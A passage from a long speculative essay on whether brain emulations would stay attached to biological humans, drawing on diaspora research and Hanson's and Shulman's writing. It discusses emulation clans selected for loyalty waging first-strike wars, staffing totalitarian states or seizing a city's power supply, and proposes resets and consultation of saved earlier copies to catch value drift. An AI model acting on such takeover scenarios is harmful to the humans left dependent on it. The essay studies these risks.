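If the activities were unrelated, the share would be 0.33, and if each perfectly predicted the others, it would be 1. A share of 0.47 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.2 between any two activities. The European loadings imply a correlation of about 0.14. So sending money only weakly predicts visiting, which fits Soehl and Waldinger's conclusion well.

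The remaining difference comes from the studies' different thresholds. Waldinger counted anyone who had ever sent money or visited as an adult as having a tie, so only 13% had none. The other study's "low" group of 89% includes people who visited once at nineteen and people who send fifty dollars at Christmas.

Descendants of migrants were more involved with the old country if their partner was a first-generation migrant from the same ethnic group. The difference was nearly half a standard deviation in Europe and a quarter of one in the United States. Having a locally born partner from the same group made little difference. The equivalent for a raised emulation would be living with an emulation who remembered being human. The causation could run either way, because people who care about the old country may look for a partner there.

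People who were more socially and culturally integrated had weaker ties, but this is partly because of how integration and ties were measured. The integration score rises when people speak their parents' language badly, and one of the three ties is following media that are often in that language. People who were more economically successful had slightly stronger ties. Population Europe, a network of demographic research institutes, summarises work on second-generation remittances in which older people and those living farther from the ancestral country were more likely to send money. Distance alone does not seem to stop people from helping.

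### Grandchildren of Turkish migrants

Few surveys follow families as far as the grandchildren, but the 2000 Families survey did. Interviewers in five regions of Turkey identified men who had left for Western Europe between 1960 and 1974, then traced their children and grandchildren.

*Transnationalität im intergenerationalen Wandel* (Baykara-Krumme, 2014) compares the three generations living in Europe. Among the migrants, 49% had sent money to relatives or friends in Turkey in the past year, compared with 32% of the grandchildren. The migrants had visited Turkey six times on average in the past five years, and the grandchildren four times. The share who felt very close to the people of Turkey fell from 58% among migrants to 38% among their children and 31% among their grandchildren.

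Migrants' grandchildren felt much less close to the people of Turkey as a whole than the migrants did, but the generations did not differ significantly in how often they contacted friends and relatives there. About a quarter of each generation were in touch nearly every day.

The survey interviewed parents as well as their children, so Baykara-Krumme could check whether parents' ties predicted their children's. Grandchildren whose parents sent money had about 1.7 times the odds of sending it themselves, and parents who visited or kept in touch often had children who did the same. But how close parents felt to the people of Turkey did not reliably predict how close their children felt.

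*Comparing generations of migrants' transnational behaviour* (2020) also found no difference in contact between generations, but it is not independent confirmation because it used the same survey, limited to 798 men. Among the migrants, 90% owned property in Turkey, compared with about a third of the grandsons. Later generations also named fewer people in Turkey as close to them, but men who named more such people did not get in touch more often.

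Voting fell the most across generations. In Turkey's 2011 election, 43% of the migrants voted, and very few of their sons or grandsons did. But Turks abroad could then vote only at border crossings and airports or in Turkey itself. That was easy for retired men who spent months there each year, while a grandson with a job in Rotterdam would have had to time his holiday around the election.

These results probably overstate how much grandchildren usually keep. A survey that begins in Turkish villages misses families who left nobody behind. The grandchildren were also young, with an average age of 24 in Baykara-Krumme's sample, and 60% of them still lived with their parents. Their contact with an aunt may well have been a few words on their mother's phone. The survey is also weaker evidence about the third generation, strictly defined, than the word "grandchildren" suggests. Only four of the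 259 grandsons in *Comparing generations* were definitely born in Europe to a parent who was also born there. Another 38 had a parent who had migrated as a child, and the birthplace of the others' parents is unknown.

### Identity outlasts language

American surveys of Hispanics include far more people whose parents and grandparents were born in the United States. The Pew Research Center's 2017 report *Hispanic Identity Fades Across Generations as Immigrant Connections Fall Away* drew on two surveys from 2015 and 2016, one of people who called themselves Hispanic and one of people with Hispanic ancestry who did not. Pew asked about language again in a 2022 survey. The table compares its results with those for families from Turkey.

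| | Migrants | Their children | Their grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men of Turkish origin who sent money to Turkey in the past year | about 50% | about 50% | about 33% |
| People of Turkish origin who feel very close to the people of Turkey | 58% | 38% | 31% |
| US Hispanics who feel connected to their family's country of origin | 82% | 69% | 44%* |
| US Hispanics who can hold a conversation in Spanish at least pretty well | 93% | 69% | 34%* |
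| US adults with Hispanic ancestry who call themselves Hispanic | 97% | 92% | 77% |

(Figures marked * include later generations as well as grandchildren.)

The Hispanic label lasts longest. Half of the great-grandchildren and later descendants of Hispanic immigrants still use it, and 78% of Hispanics told Pew that a person need not speak Spanish to count as Hispanic.

The figures for connection and language leave out people with Hispanic ancestry who no longer call themselves Hispanic. Most of them presumably feel little connection to Mexico or Cuba, so the true share of grandchildren who feel connected must be lower than 44%. Migrants, children and grandchildren alive at the same time also come from different waves of migration. The grandparents of today's Mexican American adults often arrived before 1960, when some schools punished children for speaking Spanish, so the grandchildren of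 more recent migrants may turn out differently.

Rumbaut, Massey and Bean (2006), in *Linguistic Life Expectancies*, estimated how many generations immigrant languages survive in Southern California. They used the life tables that demographers use for deaths, counting the loss of a language between one generation and the next as a death. If all immigrants spoke a language, along with 70% of their children, 30% of their grandchildren and 5% of their great-grandchildren, its life expectancy would be the sum of those shares, about two generations. For Mexican families, they estimated about three generations for speaking Spanish well and two for preferring it at home. Asian languages disappeared sooner. They expected only 5% of the great-grandchildren of newly arrived Mexicans to speak fluent Spanish, even though the region borders Mexico and has many Spanish speakers.

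A raised emulation would probably speak the same language as its founder's daughter, and could read every letter she had written. If language loss is one of the main reasons migrants' grandchildren lose touch, raised emulations may keep in touch more than those grandchildren do.

The sociologist Mirna Safi compared immigrants' cross-border ties with those of their French-born children, using France's Trajectories and Origins survey, which first interviewed about 22,000 adults in 2008 and 2009. One theory holds that migrants keep these ties because they have relatives abroad, while their children's ties depend more on how the new country treats the children. *Comparing generations* reports that she found no convincing support for this theory.

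Religion, meanwhile, passes on well. In the survey's second round, in 2019 and 2020, 91% of people raised by Muslim parents still called themselves Muslim, and 67% of those raised by Catholic parents still called themselves Catholic. Local congregations, festivals and marriages sustain a faith, whereas a tie to a cousin in Algeria depends on phone calls. A clan of emulations could likewise keep up its founder's songs, jokes and prayers indefinitely among themselves without ever calling the founder's biological relatives.

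### Do grandchildren come back?

Sociologists including W. Lloyd Warner and Leo Srole (1945) and Milton Gordon (1964) expected each generation of an immigrant family to be more like its neighbours and less tied to the old country than the one before. Later writers called this straight-line assimilation. It fits four of the five rows of the table, especially language, but it fits contact among Turkish families poorly. It also implies that the most successful descendants should have the fewest ties, but Baykara-Krumme found that grandchildren's education was unrelated to any of the ties she measured.

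In 1938 the historian Marcus Lee Hansen proposed a different pattern, telling a Swedish American historical society that "what the son wishes to forget, the grandson wishes to remember". On his account, immigrants' children are ashamed of their parents' accents and customs, but the grandchildren speak like everybody else, so they feel no such shame and are free to be curious.

If Hansen were right about ties in general, the figures should fall between migrants and their children and rise again among the grandchildren. No row of the table shows this pattern, and Baykara-Krumme looked for a revival and found none. This is not quite a fair test, because Hansen had in mind people who start historical societies and write family histories. People usually do this in middle age, and the Turkish migrants' grandchildren were mostly in their twenties. Even the revival Hansen described might not include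 contact with living relatives, since a grandson could eagerly research the family's parish in Sweden without ever writing to anyone who lived there.

In 1979 Herbert Gans called that kind of interest "symbolic ethnicity", a nostalgic pride in a tradition that people can feel without changing how they live. They cook the food at holidays, wear the badge and follow the news from the old country when something dramatic happens. Gans thought that old countries made good symbols because they were far away and identifying with them required little of people. His idea explains the table better than the other two, since the label lasts longest and takes the least effort to keep.

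If emulations' attachment to their biological relatives resembled symbolic ethnicity, a living relative who needed something might get little help. An emulation might feel warmly about being descended from a woman in Lisbon and put her picture on the wall, yet be unwilling to slow down for a call with her.

Descendants of migrants sometimes turn back towards their origins because the society around them rejects them, which Alejandro Portes and Rubén Rumbaut call "reactive ethnicity". In Baykara-Krumme's sample, grandchildren who had experienced discrimination or feared attack had about two and a half times higher odds of sending money to Turkey than other grandchildren. They did not feel closer to the people there, so they may have sent money because they planned to leave Europe.

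This reaction would probably turn emulations away from biological humans. A young Turkish German who faces prejudice in Germany can look to Turkey, because the people rejecting him do not live there. But if humans treated emulations as counterfeit people or tried to ban them, the hostility would come from the emulations' ancestral population. The emulations who felt it most would have reason to turn to one another.

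### American Jews and Israel

The longest-running argument about this kind of fading is over American Jews' attachment to Israel. Most American Jews descend from people who left Europe before Israel existed, so they are mainly attached to a people and to the state associated with it. Many have relatives in Israel, but the surveys rarely include questions about them.

Steven M. Cohen and Ari Kelman argued in *Beyond Distancing* (2007) that younger Jews were growing alienated from Israel. They asked non-Orthodox Jews in a survey whether Israel's destruction would be a personal tragedy. More than three quarters of those over 65 said yes, compared with 48% of those under 35. Cohen and Kelman thought the difference would last as the young grew older, and they attributed much of it to marriage with non-Jews.

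Theodore Sasson, Charles Kadushin and Leonard Saxe disagreed. They compared surveys that the American Jewish Committee had repeated since the 1980s and found that attachment to Israel had stayed roughly level for two decades. Young Jews were already less attached than their elders at the start of that period. If they had stayed less attached, overall attachment should have fallen as older people died. It had not, so Sasson and his colleagues concluded that people became more attached as they aged. They also thought that organised trips were strengthening young Jews' ties to Israel.

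Both sides relied on the same gap between age groups, but a single survey cannot show whether a less attached younger generation will stay distant or grow closer with age. Later figures fit Cohen and Kelman's view better. Pew found that 69% of American Jews were emotionally attached to Israel in 2013 and 58% in 2020, though it changed its method between the surveys and warned against comparing them directly. In 2020 the share was 48% among those under 30 and 67% among those 65 and over.

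A Washington Post poll in September 2025, two years into the Gaza war, found attachment among a little over a third of adults under 35 and about two thirds of those over 65. The gap between young and old had widened from about twenty points to about thirty. The war may have affected the young most, and some of them may still become attached again. The best test would be whether the people who were under 35 in 2007, now between their late thirties and early fifties, have become as attached as their elders.

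Many of the young Jews who have pulled away object to what Israel's government does. Attachment to a people depends partly on how that people behaves, but a man can disagree with his aunt's politics and still drive her to hospital. So whichever side of the dispute is right, emulations might object to how humans behave as a group and still care about their own relatives.

### Caring for a relative and identifying with a people

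The surveys mix together love for relatives a person knows and identification with a people, most of whom that person will never meet. These feelings could affect an emulation very differently. Contact with friends and relatives measures something close to the first, though it also includes dutiful calls. Feeling close to the people of Turkey, calling oneself Hispanic, and grieving at the thought of Israel's destruction all belong to the second.

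People can be attached to their relatives without being attached to their relatives' country, and the reverse. As of 2015, more than 600,000 children born in the United States were living in Mexico, many because their parents had lost jobs or faced deportation. Waldinger describes research on such children in Mexican schools. They usually had Mexican parents, spoke Spanish at home and had relatives close by, but they did not know the national anthem or the names of most Mexican states, and had no particular loyalty to the country. In Los Angeles, the pattern was often the reverse. Most grown children of immigrants said they were interested in the politics of their parents' country, but probably only half as many had ever sent money to a relative there.

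People give up money, sleep and sometimes a kidney for a sister they love, but their children don't inherit that love. Each generation forms its own attachments to the people it meets, so an emulation raised among emulations would become attached to them. An emulated man could love his biological daughter for a thousand years while the emulated child he raised felt no more than politeness towards her. If the child did get to know her, it would have a reason to protect her and whatever she needed to live on, but not other biological people.

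Identification with a people can pass to someone who has never met any of its members, and it can extend to all of them. A restraint on raised emulations would need both qualities. Such identification usually requires little of people, but it can require much more in an emergency. In 1967, when American Jews feared that Israel was about to be destroyed, they gave money on an unprecedented scale, and many of the donors had no relatives there.

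Which group an emulation identifies with also matters. A raised emulation that thought of itself as Armenian or Igbo might defend Armenians or Igbo people and care little about the rest of humanity. Like some diasporas, it might even take up their quarrels more eagerly than they do. For this attachment to protect all biological humans, emulations would have to identify with humans as such, or with the people who lived before emulations. No diaspora study measures anything like that kind of identification.

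Identification seems more likely than love for relatives to restrain raised emulations, because most of them would know no biological relatives. The evidence suggests that this restraint would be mild. Like family ties, it would probably protect humans better against killing than against heavy taxes, since an emulation could vote to tax them and still think of itself as fond of its ancestors. Some descendants of migrants will accept a cost, but only about a third of Turkish migrants' grandchildren send money to Turkey, and those who do send it to relatives and friends.

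### No host society

Most of the pressure on migrants' descendants to assimilate comes from the society around them. Schools teach them its language and history, classmates mock those who seem newly arrived, and many marry into it. Waldinger stresses how much of this happens without anyone intending it, through flags, ballgames and everyday attempts to fit in. Assimilation theories describe movement towards this surrounding society.

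Unlike the children of immigrants, the first emulations would have no established host culture to join. They would all come from human originals, and their culture would be whatever they brought with them. A better comparison might be settlers who formed the majority where they lived, such as the British in Australia. In the early twentieth century, many Australians whose parents were born in Australia still called Britain "home". More than 400,000 Australians, from a population of fewer than five million, enlisted in the First World War. Some went for the pay or the adventure, and a sizeable minority had been born in Britain. But it is hard to find a second or third generation of ordinary immigrants who gave up so much for an ancestral country.

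Australian schools, newspapers and churches spent decades teaching children that they were British. Even with such institutions, shared descent did not keep settlers loyal when they had a serious quarrel with the old country. Many of the Americans who fought Britain in 1775 were the great-grandchildren of English settlers, spoke English and had until recently thought of themselves as British.

An emulation society could also become a host society itself. After a few subjective centuries it would have its own manners, heroes and slang, which newly raised emulations would learn from their playmates. They might then be as embarrassed by a newly scanned human as an American teenager is by a cousin who has just immigrated. At a thousand times human speed, those centuries would take only a few months, so emulations might not stay in the settlers' situation for long.

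### Elders who need not die

By the time a migrant's grandchild is old enough to be curious about the old country, the grandfather who remembered it may be dead, and his siblings there are dying too. What the great-grandchildren hear about the place has passed through several people who never saw it. If each generation passed on 70% of its concern to the next, as in the earlier illustration, 17% would remain after five generations.

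Emulations need not form such a chain, because the scanned founder could still be running when his great-great-grandchildren grew up and could tell each of them about his daughter himself. If he passed on 70% of his concern to each descendant, the fifth generation would have as much of it as the first. An operator could copy him for every child, so he need not run out of time. Each child would then resemble a migrant's son or daughter, whatever the generation.

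The daughter would also still be alive. At a thousand times human speed, three generations of twenty-five years each would pass in 27 days. A migrant's great-grandchild has only distant cousins left in the village, but an emulation's great-grandchild could still meet the emulation's biological daughter. Getting to know her would be difficult, because a child running at full speed would finish its childhood before she had time for more than a few conversations. The child would have to run more slowly to spend more time with her, at least on the days she called.

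Much depends on what the elder still feels. A founder who had lost interest after five centuries would pass on his indifference just as directly, and with the authority of someone who had been there. Elders who never die might also prolong the embarrassment that Hansen described in migrants' children. The grandsons he described could enjoy the old country partly because nobody was left to tell them how much better people behaved there.

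## Which emulations get copied

An emulated founder can tell his descendants about his biological daughter only while somebody keeps running him. Operators would decide which minds to copy, which to leave switched off and which to delete. Those decisions could change how much emulations as a whole care about living humans without changing any individual emulation's feelings.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 emulations, of which 900 love a living relative and 100 don't. It makes eight copies of each of the 100 and none of the 900. It now runs 1,800 emulations, and only half of them love a living relative, although the 900 feel exactly as they did before. Someone who surveyed the workforce before and after would see attachment fall from 90% to 50% and might well attribute the drop to time and distance.

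Copying could change how attached emulations are to their biological relatives on average. Biologists call this kind of change selection. It happens when individuals differ in a trait, pass it on, and multiply at different rates because of it. Emulations would presumably differ in family feeling, and copying would pass that feeling on almost perfectly. Nobody knows whether operators would copy the more devoted emulations more or less often than others.

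### The lawyer who agrees to be cheap

Hanson argued in 1994 that copying would make selection on values, which is now slow among humans, fast again. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who, he says, averaged nine children per family for a century. A minority like that could eventually outnumber everybody else if its children kept its values, but this would take many generations, and the world now changes much faster than that. An emulated copy needs no childhood or training, so the number of copies could grow as quickly as factories built hardware and somebody paid for it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) likewise expect that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen among digital minds in a fraction of one human lifetime.

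Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more minds like her own. If somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, even though it would have to start without her job or her husband. While lawyers earn well above the lowest wage she would accept, a copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages, so she has reason to keep agreeing. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, and she stops only when it reaches her minimum.

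Even if most emulated lawyers refused to work for so little, the wage would fall to about the lowest that any capable lawyer would accept, as long as the willing few could not conspire to limit their numbers. Many of the others would lose their jobs, and a large share of all lawyers could be copies of one woman. Much of the profession would then share her feelings about her family, whether she was devoted to her mother or had not spoken to her relatives in years.

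Hanson expected investors to speed this up by looking for the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay a loan. A person whose values change easily might also give up old attachments easily. Over many rounds of copying, he expected the most successful copy lines to be those that earned the highest long-term return, which meant dropping "frills" that added nothing to productivity.

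*Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, says that selection for "pro-work individuals" is probable and warns that good things which evolved in the past may not survive selection in new circumstances. Parental love evolved among people who had to raise children to leave descendants, but an emulated mind could be copied a million times without ever having cared for anyone.

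### What a devoted mind costs and what it is worth

The most obvious disadvantage of keeping in touch with relatives is the time it takes. An hour's call each week uses about 0.6% of an emulation's life. Even that small loss could matter if wages fell until they only just covered the rent on hardware. Carl Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that under such competition, even a modest productivity advantage could let one lineage outbid others for the computers they need. A lawyer who billed 0.6% fewer hours than her rivals might then lose all her copies, not just 0.6% of them.

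Devoted people might also refuse to be copied more often. A lawyer who adores her husband knows that her copy would have to live without him, which gives her more reason to refuse than a colleague whose marriage ended years ago. An emulation that wants to send money home also needs a wage above bare subsistence, unlike one with nobody to support.

Attachment to relatives could instead make an emulation more likely to be copied, because employers and lenders need to trust it. An employer who gives an emulation access to company accounts, or a lender who pays for its hardware, wants a mind that will not cheat or vanish. An emulation with a daughter in the same legal jurisdiction has more to lose by defaulting. People who stay loyal to their relatives may also be more reliable in general, and employers already pay for reliability in human workers.

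Devotion could also make people more willing to be copied. A father with a disabled son might accept a thousand copies if each set aside a tenth of one per cent of its pay, because together they would send home one full wage. That wage might not buy much, since Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little to keep a human alive. But biological humans would own most of the capital at first, and some might pay extra for workers who loved a human.

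Employers seem to have a more dependable reason to avoid copying emulations with family ties than to favor them. Any employer can count the hours lost to family, but family feeling is only an indirect sign of honesty, and a clerk may steal because his child is ill. Operators could also test honesty directly by putting a thousand copies of a candidate through staged temptations, and they would learn far more from this than from its contact with relatives. Family ties would keep their commercial value mainly in work such as nursing or teaching, where biological customers might care whom their emulation loved.

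### A hundred copying rounds

A small handicap matters if it recurs. Suppose 90% of emulations are attached to living relatives, and in every copying round each of them leaves 2% fewer copies than an unattached emulation does. A copying round here means one turnover of the population, after which the new copies become the stock from which operators make the next. The attached share after n rounds is

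attached share = 0.9·wⁿ / (0.9·wⁿ + 0.1)

where w is the number of copies an attached emulation leaves for every one that an unattached emulation leaves, here 0.98. The share falls to half when 0.98ⁿ equals one ninth, after about 109 rounds. With a 5% handicap it takes about 43.

| Copying rounds | 2% fewer copies | 5% fewer copies | 2% more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 76% | 93% |
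| 43 | 79% | 50% | 95% |
| 109 | 50% | 3% | 99% |
| 200 | 14% | 0.03% | 99.8% |

The last column shows what happens if employers or laws favour attached minds. A subsidy that gave attached emulations 3% more copies than they would otherwise have would turn a 2% handicap into an advantage of nearly 1%. But if a government waited until the attached share had fallen to half, the same subsidy would need about 235 rounds to bring it back to 90%, roughly twice as long as the decline took.

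The speed of this change would depend on how long each round lasts. If each round doubled the population, 109 rounds would multiply it by about 6 × 10³², which no supply of computers could support. Hanson limits his projections to twenty doublings, which would leave the attached share at 86%. For the share to change faster, operators would have to replace existing minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make operators erase "obsolete" minds often and run newer ones on the same hardware. At a thousand times human speed, 109 rounds would take 40 days if operators picked new templates once every subjective year, and almost eleven years if they did so once per century-long career. Eleven years is far longer than Hanson expects the era to last.

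Much of the copying in his economy would not count as a round. When a company starts a million copies from one saved state and ends them after an hour, none of them leaves successors. The company can reuse that state for years without changing what the next template feels.

Selection also needs differences to act on, and these could run out. Hanson thought that once a few people's copies had filled a trade, further change would depend on how fast values drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances. Drift in individuals could then give selection new differences to act on. A clan descended from one devoted father starts out uniform, but after a few subjective centuries some members may have become less attached to his daughter. If those members work longer hours, the company will copy them, and the clan's average attachment would fall faster than that of a typical member. An operator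 who wanted the clan to stay devoted could instead copy the members who had remained most attached.

A country whose laws favoured attached minds would face competition from countries without such laws. Hanson warned in 1994 that without world government a ban on uploading would only delay it until some other country went ahead, and Shulman expects costly rules on emulations to come under the same pressure. If a rule slowed a country's growth by 2%, its economy would double 19.6 times while a rival's doubled 20 times, and it would end up about 24% smaller than the rival's. If the rule slowed growth by 10%, it would end up 75% smaller. A small legal preference for attached minds might therefore survive this competition, but a large one probably would not.

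### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's main concern is loyalty. He expects competition to favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

A group of emulations that do not mind being deleted can use hardware in ways that other groups cannot. It can save a worker's state regularly, find the moment when that worker was sharpest, start a copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs of under an hour. A devoted father's sharpest moment might be a morning when he had not thought about his daughter, so every copy would love her without having her on its mind. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. It would not need courts to stop its members selling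 pirated versions of themselves.

Some living people might already agree to be deleted if a copy of them carried on. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Somebody who thinks the person survives could see being deleted, while last night's copy carries on, as no worse than forgetting a party. Others might care about a cause more than about themselves, like a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Shulman adds that even a woman who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care about one another, since she would value each of them.

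His starkest example is a war in which each of two powers can completely destroy the other by striking first, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death and would presumably not attack. A superorganism would lose 90% of its members, rebuild the hardware with the spoils and run the same minds again. This probably overstates the contrast, because ordinary emulations could keep backups somewhere safe and lose only their recent memories.

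Biological relatives have no backups, so if the aggressor's members had fifty living relatives at home, they should expect to lose about 45 of them permanently. A superorganism that loved those people would have a strong reason not to strike, and for the same reason it would be a weaker competitor than one that loved nobody who could die. This restraint would protect more strangers than any other that attachment might produce, because the superorganism could keep its own relatives safe only by keeping the peace. It is also the restraint that the kind of competition Shulman describes would most directly select against.

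His definition doesn't require members to stop loving their families, and he says many combinations of values would produce the necessary self-sacrifice. Copies of one man would all have the same daughter, so her safety could easily be one of the group's aims. A father who would die for his child is closer to what such a group needs than a selfish man, and a company that promised to look after her might gain his complete loyalty. Ties that compete with the group are at greater risk. A father who hesitated in a staged test, when the group's interest conflicted with his daughter's, would not become the template for further copies.

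People outside the family would depend on what the chosen mind cared about. Shulman imagines billions of copies of one saved state staffing an army, a civil service and a police force, with each copy replaced by a fresh one before its views could change. Such a staff could uphold a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Mutually suspicious superorganisms might still keep treaties by sending joint inspection teams, with copies from each side watching everybody. Biological humans would have no copies to send, so they would need emulations willing to represent them. Shulman concludes that people might do best to select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations carefully, since later groups would develop from them.

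### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that minds with shared values can coordinate better, but doubts that the gain would be large or that shared values would be easy to achieve. Successful species and organisations often enforce strong loyalty within a body, a team or a firm, but achieve far less across a nation or the world. Parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, and their values may shift as a result. Finding and removing these differences could take a lot of resources. He adds that even minds with identical values can coordinate poorly.

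Using brief copies of one central mind as a workforce would also hold back innovation. Copies that spend years on different tasks become good at different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The single version that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist for that task. Hanson also doesn't expect testing for loyalty to gain much, because genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting human minds to work in loyal teams, and making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

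He thinks property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. Selection would favour minds that accepted such terms peacefully, but this requires much less than devotion to a superorganism. He concedes that workers in one trade may all be copies of the same highly trained emulation and would coordinate a bit better as a result, but he sees no reason to expect this to spread to larger scales.

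Hanson and Shulman agree that copying would select for minds that tolerate short lives, but they differ over how much else a mind would have to give up. In Hanson's account, an emulation owes its employer honest work and may love whomever it likes if it can pay for the time, so the expense would do most of the damage to family ties. In Shulman's account, a rival loyalty could itself disqualify a mind. A commenter under *Shulman On Superorgs* suggested a position between them, in which members of a superorganism would need to share only one value, putting its orders above their own lives. They could then love their families and still harm them if ordered to.

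Hanson's objections look stronger against worldwide superorganisms than against ones that are merely large. Firms already do well with a few standard products, and a clan of a hundred million accountants does not need to be inventive. But biological humans would be safer with many clans than with one. If thousands of clans with different founders survived, some would almost certainly be attached to living people and could object to what the others did. A single surviving clan would leave biological humans dependent on one founder's feelings. If that founder were drawn at random from a population that was 90% attached, the chance of an unattached ruler would be one in ten, but competition would not choose the founder at random.

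### Who emigrates, and who would volunteer

Human migration provides some evidence that people with close family ties are less likely to leave. Knudsen (2019), in *Those Who Stayed*, studied emigration from Denmark, Norway and Sweden between 1850 and 1920. She traced 936,125 boys from early censuses to passenger lists or later censuses, and 5.4% had emigrated. Boys who had lived with a grandparent were 0.5 percentage points less likely to emigrate than otherwise similar boys, and those who lived in a parent's native district were 0.8 points less likely. Boys with common first names, which she treats as a sign that their parents valued fitting in, were also more likely to stay. Knudsen (2021), under the same title, used records of 1.5 million emigrants and 10 million people who stayed, and reached the same conclusion.

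The effect on the places they left resembles the example of the company with 1,000 emulations. Districts became more collectivist at first simply because of who had left, and Knudsen finds traces of the difference in surveys from 1981 to 2012. The differences between individual boys are small, however. She adjusted for farms and parents' property, but households with a grandparent may have differed in ways no census recorded.

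Emigration usually selects people once, but copying could select emulations repeatedly. Half a percentage point out of 5.4 is a reduction of about 9%. If attached emulations left 9% fewer copies than unattached ones in every round, their share of the population would fall from 90% to 50% in about 23 rounds. Reluctance to emigrate is not the same as reluctance to be copied, so this figure only illustrates how a modest human difference would add up.

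In Scandinavia the selection weakened in decades when more people were leaving a district or had already left it, presumably because emigrants no longer had to leave everyone they knew behind. Scanning might follow the same pattern. If it destroyed the brain, the first volunteers would tend to be people with few close ties, and more devoted people would follow once their friends and relatives had been scanned. By then, copies of the first volunteers might have taken most of the jobs. Hanson thought that if scanning was expensive, or hardware cheap enough for early emulations to run very fast, billions of copies of the first few dozen could fill almost every kind of job.

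He also suggested that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival. A man frozen for sixty years might have no living relative he had ever met. But some people with strong family ties would also have good reason to be scanned early. A dying mother of small children would lose little from a destructive scan and might want it more than anyone. A firm that recruited its first volunteers in hospices could therefore begin with emulations far more devoted to their families than one that recruited unattached young engineers.

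## Ways to keep attachment alive

A firm that recruited dying parents as its first emulations would still have to keep them devoted to their families through subjective centuries of work. Nobody has tried to preserve a mind's love for its relatives, but writers on emulation and AI have suggested several ways to keep a mind's values stable, and most would apply to family feeling. These methods address different causes of fading attachment, so one that protects an emulation from the effects of long experience may do nothing about lost contact or about employers who prefer to copy somebody else.

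### Resets and agreed lifetimes

The most direct method is to limit how long each emulation runs. Shulman suggests that members of his self-sacrificing superorganisms could consent to deletion after a set time, before their values diverged. The operator would first test copies of one saved state, and inspect the running software, until it clearly understood their loyalties. Every later copy of that state would start with the same loyalties.

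For an emulated father, the obvious state to return to is one saved soon after the scan. The table shows how well this would work if his attachment halved every 60 subjective years, as in the steady curve used earlier.

| Subjective time between resets | Attachment left just before a reset | Calendar time between resets at speed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 9 hours |
| 5 years | 94% | 1.8 days |
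| 20 years | 79% | 7 days |
| 100 years | 31% | 37 days |

Resetting him every five subjective years would preserve nearly all of his feeling for his daughter, but their relationship could not develop any further. If she called once a week, he would be reset three or four times between calls and would never remember her previous call. When she was forty, he would still know her only as she was at twenty-five, and she would have to tell him every week that he had grandchildren.

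An operator could avoid this by updating the saved state only through family contact. It would run the father at human speed for an hour's call each week, save him, and switch him off until the next one. Working copies would start from the latest save and end when their tasks were done. After fifty years, the saved father would have lived through 2,600 hours (less than four months) since his scan, nearly all of them with his daughter.

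Resets erase everything the working copies learn. An engineer who always restarts from the same state never improves, so the operator would have to either accept this or save a more experienced copy, along with whatever else had changed in him. Resets therefore suit short tasks best. They would also leave few differences within a clan for selection to act on, but they could not stop a rival clan that makes no family calls from underbidding it.

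### Asking an earlier self

A saved mind can also stay switched off and serve as a reference. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how an institution might keep its goals stable for millions of years. It deals mainly with newly designed AI, which it expects to arrive before emulations, but it also considers stored human minds, which it compares with written texts. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a technology they never imagined, because they wrote down too little of what they believed, but a saved mind could be woken and asked. Error-correcting storage in many places would keep the mind intact, and its values would have had no time to drift if it were consulted soon after waking.

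If a council of emulations wanted to take over the power supply of the city where the daughter lives, it could wake a saved copy of her father from the week after his scan, tell him what he needs to know and ask whether he objects. This would work best for very fast emulations, whose drift is the most worrying. Even if they had lived through eight subjective centuries at a thousand times human speed, the copy's knowledge of his daughter would be less than ten months out of date. But he would know nothing of what emulations had done in those centuries, and whoever briefed him could influence his answer.

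*AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking many copies and giving each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than their values is affecting the outcome. Another check is to give a less-informed copy an accurate summary of what a better-informed copy now wants. If the less-informed copy is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the better-informed copy's values have probably drifted.

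The judge should also not think for too long. Some plans for safe AI defer to what a person would conclude after thinking for ten thousand years. One critic of these plans distinguishes thinking that solves a set problem from thinking that changes the thinker's values. Ten copies of a mathematician who each spend a subjective week on ten theorems seem fairly safe, but one copy left alone to think about morality for ten thousand years is almost certain to drift. The critic adds that nobody would trust the conclusions of researchers shut away for ten years without the internet, yet people accept much the same plan when it involves a simulation.

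Defenders reply that the simulated thinkers could spend their first few years working out protections against drift and could live in a virtual town with their friends and families. The critic doubts he could protect himself this way but thinks company might help. By this reasoning, it would be better to ask the emulated father about the power supply and let him sleep on the question than to put him in charge of the city.

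A reference copy would give the daughter an advocate who still cared about her, but only for as long as the running emulations agreed to obey him. It would not revive the running emulation's love for her. Waking him for a day would take almost no hardware. Getting the running emulations to accept his veto would be harder, because after eight centuries they might see little reason to take orders from a bewildered ancestor.

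### Keeping in step with a living original

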